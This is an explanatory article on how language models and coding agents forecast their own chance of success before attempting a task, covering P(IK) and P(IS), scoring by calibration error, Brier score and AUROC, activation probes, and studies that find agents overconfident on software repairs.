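# Language-model agents predicting their own success before attempting a task

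## What is a self-forecast, and how is it scored?

A self-forecast is the probability of success that a language model gives, or that a researcher reads from the model's internal state, before the model attempts a question or a task. The attempt may be a one-line answer to a trivia question or the work of an agent, a language model that completes a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file search and reading what they return. Runs cost money and failed runs can do damage, so someone who knew the odds beforehand could give the task to a stronger model or do it by hand. Most research on how far to trust a language model's output has dealt with single questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers in the area and found almost nothing on agents before 2024, then a rapid rise from 2025.

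*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who has to repair a faulty login service. Before she gives the bug to a coding agent, she asks for its chance of success. The answer, given before any code is written, is 72%, and the reasons offered are that the issue is well defined and the error message points directly to the fault. A second agent, which monitors the work partway through, puts the chance at 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and gives 92%, and a fourth, told to look for bugs, gives 85%, but the patch fails.

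One failure is weak evidence against a 72% forecast of success. If such forecasts are accurate, about 28 of every 100 tasks given that forecast should fail, and this could be one of them. Judging the forecast requires many tasks and a way to score them together. It also requires determining which of the four numbers is a forecast.

### What the probability refers to

For single questions, the standard quantity is P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which is the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). To find the true value, they had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the share of correct answers. A question with 20 right answers out of 30 has a true P(IK) of about 0.67.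 "Know" is a loose word for this, because a model can also be right by chance. A footnote credits the researcher Owain Evans with an example: if the question asks for any composite number up to 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed". In symbols,

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I),

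where I stands for the information available when the estimate is made. That might be the bug report and the existing code, or those plus half a run, or those plus a finished patch. The forecaster and the worker only have to share the underlying model M. In the experiments they are separate agents with different instructions, so the "self" in a self-forecast is the model, and no single run has to look inward at its own progress.

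All four of the engineer's numbers are therefore estimates of P(IS), but only the 72% is a self-forecast. The 78% is an estimate made during the attempt, and the 92% and 85% are after-the-fact confidence, the probability that finished work is correct. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) make the same distinction between "in-advance" and "after-the-fact" confidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, and note that researchers have given the in-advance kind much less attention. The difference matters most when failure is expensive, because an engineer who hears 30% beforehand can still decline to start, but she has already paid for the patch by the time a reviewing agent doubts it.

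A self-forecast also needs a definition of success, because a model that samples its words at random may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Its chance of being right depends on how people run it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to count a success: a single deterministic answer is right, the most common answer among several samples is right, or at least one of several samples is right. A question can be very hard by one of these standards and easy by another, so a forecast applies only to a model run in a particular way. Measuring the true success rate also takes many runs. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from their smaller models but had the resources for only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, too few to distinguish a true rate of 0.5 from one of 0.4 or 0.6. Agents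 take even longer to measure because each sample is a whole run, which took up to 15 minutes in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues. Experimenters therefore commonly run each task once and compare the forecast with 1 for success or 0 for failure.

### Four ways to obtain an estimate

The obvious way to get a self-forecast is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan and colleagues did this with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the model each problem, told it not to solve it, warned that a later failure would be a costly mistake, and asked for only a percentage. The model then wrote the code in a separate exchange, and the benchmark's tests checked whether it worked. This method requires access only to the model's text and costs almost nothing extra. Its drawback is that the percentage is itself generated text. Lin and colleagues report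 that its calibration changes with the wording of the prompt, and that models tend to give high, round figures.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a researcher can treat the probability of the model's whole answer as its confidence. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested this on T5, BART and GPT-2, found the probabilities poorly calibrated, and tried ways of correcting them. The problem arises partly because the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this in multiple-choice questions by labeling the options with letters, so that one token stood for each option. For open questions, they showed the model its own proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to "True",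 which they called P(True). P(True) measures confidence after the fact, because it requires an answer to judge. An experimenter could get a self-forecast in a similar way by asking the model whether it will succeed, before any answer exists, and measuring the probability of "yes".

Repeated sampling takes many answers to one question and treats the share that agree as confidence. It can't produce a forecast before the attempt, because it consists of attempts. For an agent, it requires several complete runs, and agreement between them is hard to define. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls can return different results if something has changed in between. Sampling is mainly useful for evaluating forecasts, since checking the samples against an answer key gives the success rate that a forecast is meant to predict.

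The remaining method trains something to produce the number. Kadavath and colleagues added a "value head", an extra output that gives P(IK), and trained it together with the whole model on the results of the 30 samples. They had also considered training the model to state its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten, saw no major gain from that in early experiments, and kept the head. A probe is lighter. It leaves the model as it is and reads the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything. They averaged the activations over questions the model went on to get right, averaged them again over those it got wrong, and took the difference between the averages as a direction,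 w. With h for the activations on a new question and m for the midpoint between the two averages, the score is

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

that is, how far along the direction the new question lies. The result is a position and not a probability. It can rank questions from likely failures to likely successes, but someone has to convert it before it can count as 70% or 20%. Lugoloobi and colleagues used logistic regression for their probes of a single right-or-wrong outcome, which yields a probability directly.

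The access and cost entries below follow the comparison by Lin and colleagues, with cost in multiples of one ordinary use of the model.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Available before the attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text only | About 1 | Yes, if the question comes first |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of tokens | About 1 | Not when they describe an answer |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | One per sample | No |
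| Trained head or probe | Internal activations | About 1, after training | Yes, if read at the end of the prompt |

Ensuring that a model forecasts before attempting the task is harder than the table suggests. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working, often hidden from the user, before their visible reply. When asked for its chance of solving a short programming problem, such a model can solve the problem in that working and base its forecast on the result, whatever the prompt instructs. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero on short tasks. To test models with reasoning turned on, they used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, and allowed up to 70 tool calls. An agent can't complete these repairs by reasoning alone because it hasn't yet opened the files containing the relevant code. Kaddour and colleagues also used long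 repairs. They let the forecasting agent read files, search them and inspect their history, but blocked it from editing or running anything because they worried that an agent free to try out a fix would anchor on its own half-finished solution.

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that switching reasoning off is a significant limitation, because their figures for short tasks describe reasoning models without their main advantage. A probe avoids this problem because a researcher can read it at the end of the prompt and then let the model reason at any length, but the reading becomes less accurate with more reasoning. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high on mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but a linear probe's ability to tell successes from failures fell from 0.78 to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A more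 flexible probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained. Still, the more work a model does between the forecast and the answer, the more can happen that the forecast could not take into account.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on each of five tasks and solves three of them. It forecasts 0.6 on each of five other tasks and solves one. Its average forecast is 0.75 and its success rate is 0.40. Its overconfidence is the difference, 0.35.

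Calibration is a stricter demand. Forecasts are calibrated when the tasks that receive a given probability succeed at that rate, so that about 70% of the tasks at 0.7 work out. The agent fails this at both levels: its 0.9 tasks succeed 60% of the time and its 0.6 tasks 20% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over groups of similar forecasts, with each group weighted by its size:

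ECE = Σ (size of group / number of tasks) × |mean forecast in group − success rate in group|.

The ECE here is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35. It equals the overconfidence only because the agent's forecasts were too high for both groups. If they had been too high for one group and too low for the other, the errors would have offset each other in the overconfidence but not in the ECE.

The Brier score doesn't require grouping the forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. For a forecast of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.81 if the agent fails the task and 0.01 if it solves it. The squared differences for the ten tasks add up to 3.25, so the Brier score is 0.325. This is worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by forecasting 0.5 every time.

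An engineer with ten tasks and time for five runs would most like to know whether the agent gives higher forecasts to the tasks that succeed. None of the measures above isolates this ability, which is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The agent's four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success had the higher forecast (0.9 against 0.6) in 12 pairs, the forecasts were tied in ten, and the failure had the higher forecast in two. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

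If the agent had forecast 0.6 wherever it gave 0.9, and 0.2 wherever it gave 0.6, its forecasts would still rank the tasks in the same order. The table shows the effect of this change, along with two other sets of forecasts for the same ten tasks.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
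| 0.6 and 0.2 (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 (swapped) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The correction removes all of the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the tasks are still ranked in the same order. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose AUROC for their probe because rescaling the scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same. The probe's raw scores therefore work as well as probabilities.

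The constant forecast shows why calibration alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always gives the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which task will fail. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so it is worse for the constant forecast (0.24) than for the corrected forecasts (0.20). Lin and colleagues use a decomposition from the statistician Allan Murphy to separate the two effects. The success rate of 0.40 sets a base of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Miscalibration adds to this base, and separating easy tasks from hard ones subtracts from it. The original forecasts score 0.24 + 0.125 − 0.04 = 0.325. The correction removes the 0.125 and leaves the 0.04 unchanged. On these ten tasks, the agent's bad calibration raised its original score about three times as much as its ability to tell the two groups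 apart lowered it.

The swapped forecasts have no overconfidence, yet they are the worst in the table. A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts. If all ten swapped forecasts are in one group, their ECE drops from 0.40 to 0 because the mean forecast equals the success rate. The corrected forecasts get an ECE of 0.40 when each task has its own group, even though they are as well calibrated as ten tasks can show. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, which is sensible with thousands of questions but leaves only ten tasks in each group when there are a hundred.

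AUROC is also imprecise when the sample is small. For one model's forecasts on 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.75, which is fairly good. The meaning of the score also depends on which tasks are paired. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well on a mixed collection of tasks just by recognising which ones are hard.

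### What past outcomes can repair

Anyone with a record of the agent's earlier forecasts and results could have produced the corrected row of the table without insight into any task, by replacing each forecast of 0.9 with 60% and each forecast of 0.6 with 20%, the success rates in the record. Statisticians routinely make such corrections. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve from old forecasts to old outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the confidence estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave after attempting tasks. The average estimate was far above the model's success rate of 35%, and Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The original AUROC was 0.58, which a rising curve cannot improve. Because the estimates separated successes from failures so poorly, much of the reduction in ECE must have come from moving every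 estimate down towards 35%.

The translation works only while new tasks resemble the old ones. Lin and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for agents, because situations late in a run can differ from the earlier ones used to fit the curve. When the tasks are similar enough, a user can correct for overconfidence without changing the model.

The same correction cannot fix a poor ranking. If an agent gives 0.9 to two tasks and succeeds at only one, any correction will change both forecasts to the same number, however long the agent's record is. The swapped forecasts are a partial exception. Their AUROC of 0.29 means that the order is informative but backwards, so reversing it raises the AUROC to 0.71. Reversing the order does not help when the AUROC is near 0.5. Improving the ranking then takes evidence that the forecast did not use before, such as a closer look at the code or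 a reading of the model's activations.

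## Can a model tell whether it knows an answer before answering?

Self-forecasts are easiest to test on single questions. A researcher can give a model thousands of them, sample many answers to each and grade the results automatically. Little else can go wrong, because the model doesn't depend on files or tools. A model that couldn't forecast its success on single questions would have a poor chance of forecasting it on a long repair task.

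### Training P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. They put ten solved examples before each question so that the model would nearly always reply in a format that a string comparison could grade, then sampled 30 answers per question. Each answer became one training case, so a question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared in the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know".

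The value head outputs a probability p for "I know". The training used cross-entropy loss, which charges −log p for every "I know" label and −log(1 − p) for every "I don't know" label. For a question with k right answers out of n, the total is

L(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p).

This is smallest where k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/n. The copies therefore train the head towards predicting 20/30, the share of correct answers, even though each label is either 0 or 1. A fractional target like this is called a soft label.

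The head produces a score at every token, but Kadavath and colleagues computed the loss only at the last token of the question and used the score from that same position in testing. They trained the whole model along with the head, so training could change both how the model represents a question and how the head computes a score from that representation.

The largest of their four models had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On trivia questions not seen in training, its P(IK) was very well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864. A question counted as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right. The smallest models had larger calibration errors. Kadavath and colleagues then applied the trivia-trained head to other tasks and compared it with a head trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the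 missing last word of a passage. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four kinds of task (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
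| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that a head can rank questions well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic problems better than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. The error must have come mostly from the level of the probabilities, since training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by nearly four fifths while the AUROC had little room to rise. On LAMBADA, the head gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always predicting 0.5.

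Outside trivia, the head was mostly underconfident. Broader training didn't fully fix its calibration, and on GSM8K it made the head overconfident instead. The Brier scores for GSM8K look good mainly because the model failed most of those problems, so low forecasts scored well. Users who apply a trained forecaster to a new kind of question can therefore expect it to keep some of its ranking ability but lose its calibration.

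The head responded sensibly to extra text, even though it had trained on bare questions. On a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Across TriviaQA, shorter articles raised the score more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On GSM8K, larger portions of a correct worked solution generally raised P(IK). Worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer produced lower scores than correct ones but still partly misled the model, and solutions to a different problem lowered the score. The forecast thus depended on the supplied text as well as the question's wording, but a comparison of two differently trained models gave only weak evidence that it was specific to the model making it.

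As in the composite-number example, P(IK) can be accurate even when some of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses. Any multiple-choice test has this problem, which is one reason Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only open questions in their later study of probes.

### Before the answer and after it

With P(True), the model checks a specific answer that it has proposed. But Kadavath and colleagues found that their models did this badly without help, with P(True) for a typical answer close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Including twenty solved examples in the prompt improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, more on short answers than on code and math. With this help, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

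Models have difficulty judging their own answers partly because they already found those answers plausible enough to write. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when the answers were their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a version of the test that doesn't require access to token probabilities. Each model sees a question with its own earlier answer and picks one of ten verbal grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

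These results came from models that had only learned to continue text. The companies that make chatbots train them further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. When Kadavath and colleagues examined the answer probabilities of such a model, it looked badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions, and they largely repaired it by changing one number, the temperature. A model computes a raw score z for each option, and the temperature T divides the scores before they become probabilities:

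probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even without changing which option is favored. At T = 2.5, the value that worked on all three sets, two options at 99% and 1% become about 86% and 14%. This adjustment applied to the probabilities of answers, not to P(IK), and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that no temperature could fix.

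Recent chat models have had much more of this training, and their stated forecasts are weak. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their probability of success before they answered each question and their confidence afterward. Averaged over the two models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on math and 0.73 on logical reasoning. Five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored 0.61, 0.59 and 0.56. Confidence stated after answering predicted correctness better in nearly every setting, usually by a modest amount. The gain was largest in math, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question.

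The 0.61 isn't strictly comparable with the 0.864 of a much less capable model from 2022, because Kale balanced the question sets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, and used other questions besides TriviaQA. Still, Kadavath and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of its own results, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only received a prompt. Although these newer models are more capable, a prompt alone evidently isn't enough for them to predict well whether they'll answer correctly.

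### What the question alone reveals

A weak stated forecast could mean that the model has no better information, or that it has some but fails to put it into words. Question-only probes can distinguish these possibilities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They fitted each probe on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

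| Questions | Probe fitted on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the probe outperformed stated confidence for every model, and several models' stated confidence scored at or near 0.50. But on simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91, ahead of its probe at 0.84.

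About 160 labeled questions were enough to give the probe a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. A conventional classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, and nothing from inside the model, ranked trivia questions better than the probe for five of the six models. It did worse than the probe on most of the other factual sets, so the probe's advantage was mainly in transfer.

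The probes trained on trivia did not transfer to the math word problems in GSM8K. They worked on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the failure was not due to numbers alone. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, which shows that the activations held some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction from the one for trivia. The directions for the smaller factual sets were also mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and birth years. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took this as a sign that some probes had picked up cues specific to one set of questions. Anyone using such a probe would need labeled examples of each kind of question it is meant to cover.

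Some of the models replied "I don't know" although the prompt urged them to answer. The probe gave these questions very low scores, lower than those of the questions that the models attempted and got wrong. The models therefore abstained only on the questions with the lowest scores, and kept guessing on a wide range of others with low scores. Among the correct answers from Mistral 7B, the probe scored the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein highest.

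The five open models Kale tested show a similar gap between their activations and their stated forecasts. Linear probes on activations from before the answer improved AUROC over the stated forecast by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on math. They also reduced ECE by 0.18 on factual questions and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on math. The AUROC gain is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the forecasts. A probe fitted on labeled answers can improve ECE just by learning the model's overall success rate, which a prompted model isn't given.

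A prompt can recover part of this information if the researcher reads token probabilities instead of asking the model for a percentage. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the Qwen2.5 family, the AUROC was 0.52 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.82 for the largest (32 billion). Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67.

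Fu and colleagues then trained each model on new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly afterwards, but in six of them the forecast became worse at distinguishing questions the model would get right from those it would miss. The three-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 39% to 51% correct while its AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, barely above chance. Some models now underestimated their chances on questions they could answer correctly, and larger ones tended to predict success on questions they went on to miss. Training had changed what the models could answer without a matching change in the forecast, so anyone relying on such a forecast would have to check it again after each update to the model.

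Fu and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B competition math problems and repeatedly asked it a similar question as it worked, whether it could solve the problem correctly. The probability of "yes" moved towards 0 or 1 as the solution got longer. However, they compared these intermediate probabilities with the model's own final "yes" or "no", not with whether the solution was right. The result shows that the model settles on a judgment about whether it can solve the problem, but that judgment could still be wrong.

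### Comparison with people

Studies have often found that people, too, make errors when forecasting their own test results, overestimating themselves on hard tests and underestimating themselves on easy ones. Moore and Healy proposed in 2008 that this happens because people have only partial information about how they will do, so their estimates stay too close to the middle.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, with ten questions per prompt. In one condition, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it read the questions and estimated how many it could answer, without answering any. Like people, the models tended to be underconfident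 on easy sets and overconfident on hard ones, but their estimates changed less with difficulty. The human figures came from Moore and Healy's original study, whose questions were no longer available, so people and models answered different questions and only the patterns can be compared.

Asking for the forecast first reduced expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, from 17.9 to 13.2 percentage points for GPT-4o, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 24.7 to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B. Xu and colleagues report an improvement of about 64% for GPT-4o, but their column of averages swaps the GPT-4o and Claude figures, and the nine scores give about 26%. Much of the improvement came from lower estimates, which help on hard questions but can increase the error on easy ones. In college biology, where Claude and Llama got about 90% right, ECE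 rose from 7.9 to 17.1 for Claude and from 5.0 to 17.1 for Llama. A forecast given as a count out of ten also doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong.

Xu and colleagues also found that models told to answer as an expert gave higher confidence estimates than models told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. A stated forecast therefore at least partly reflects how confident someone in that role would be expected to sound.

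In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks. In one study, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 questions about whether an obscure quantity was above or below a given number. They predicted their score after three practice questions with feedback, then estimated it again at the end. Each chatbot took the test 100 times.

| | Correct answers (of 22) | Forecast before | Estimate after |
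|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

The people's average forecast was almost exactly right, but only because their errors canceled out. A typical person's forecast was off by 3.5 questions, about as much as ChatGPT-4o's and more than either Claude model's. People also scored barely above the 11 expected from coin flips, so they had little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. Their confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest AUROC, at 0.65.

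In a guessing game with drawings, Gemini predicted that it would recognize ten of 20 sketches but recognized fewer than one on average. Afterward, it estimated that it had recognized more than 14. ChatGPT's prediction of 13.2 was close to its true score of 12.5 and better calibrated than people's predictions, but its estimate rose to 16.1 after the task. People's estimates became more accurate after they did the task. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on how hard the task felt, a cue that chatbots presumably lack. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates also improved in both studies that included it.

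These results seem to conflict with Kale's finding that confidence is better after the answer, but the tasks differ in more than timing. Kale's models judged one answer that was in front of them, whereas the chatbots in these studies had to estimate a total for a whole round. The models are also at least a generation apart. How models compare with people depends on the measure. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people judging their own answers overestimated their accuracy by only 4 points on average, far less than any language model of comparable accuracy. When Cash and colleagues compared the average size of errors, so that overestimates and underestimates didn't cancel out, the chatbots did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and worse in seven.

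### Knowing an answer and producing it

P(IK) treats a fact as known if the model tends to produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a different test, which was whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each of about 1,700 questions on subjects such as who wrote a book or who married whom, they drew 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then scored every candidate in several ways and measured, for each question,

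K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

Some of the scores used only what an outside observer could measure, such as the probability of generating the answer, or P(True). Another came from a probe on the model's activations as the model read the question and a candidate answer together, so it was not a forecast made before answering. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probe ranked the answers better than any outside measure. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

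One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. P(True) was 98% for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and every right answer above every wrong one. For about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it.

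The gap between what a model knows and what it answers appears even on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick an option. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes fitted to the same activations, one to identify the correct option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe found the correct option more often than the model did, and the second predicted the model's choice, often with over 90% accuracy.

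A self-forecast depends on the second kind of information. Gemma would have been right to forecast a near-zero chance of naming the maker of the Volvo B58, whatever its activations encode about the bus. But that forecast would have been little help in choosing a fix, since a better way of extracting the answer might have worked as well as a stronger model. Gekhman and colleagues tried one such method, letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, and average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. The further gain came from answers that the probe could pick out but the models never wrote.

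## Can an agent tell whether it will complete a long task?

Writing a short program is more demanding than answering a trivia question, because one wrong line can make an otherwise sound program fail its tests. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts for 1,140 Python tasks from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, with AUROC scores comparable to those Cash and colleagues found for chatbots on trivia and drawings.

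More capable models didn't generally forecast better. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four tests of coding and academic knowledge. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise along that order. The fall in overconfidence is weak evidence of better forecasting by itself, because a model that gives the same forecasts but solves more tasks becomes less overconfident without getting better at predicting which tasks it can solve. The rise in AUROC is harder to explain that way, but it started from a low level, and most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

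Each of these programs fits in a single reply. An agent that repairs a large project has to find the faulty code, work out what is wrong and change several files, so it has more ways to fail. It also collects evidence as it works, so its estimates should improve along the way if it uses that evidence well.

### Forecasts for software repairs

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate before the attempt and could read the bug report and the original repository. Another made its estimate after the attempt and could also read the patch and explore the patched code. Neither could run any code. The table includes a variant of the post-attempt review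 in which the agent was prompted to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
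| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after, looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. Always forecasting each model's overall success rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 0.3. Gemini's forecasts were so close to 100% that they could hardly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

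For all three models, the estimates made before the repair ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, even though the reviewing agent had strictly more information. The evidence is weak because no single difference is statistically significant. Claude's AUROC, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.78 before the repair and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Three differences in the same direction are suggestive, but they aren't independent tests because all three models worked on the same 100 tasks.

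Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task was. One task asked for a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. An agent that saw only the repository gave a 45% chance of success. The fix needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, and the agent identified this as the main risk because it had no reference in which to look up the name. The agent that reviewed the finished patch gave 82%, citing features such as its handling of different software versions and judging the logic sound. This agent had no better source for the setting's name but didn't mention the problem, and the patch failed. This single example was picked to illustrate the explanation, which remains a conjecture.

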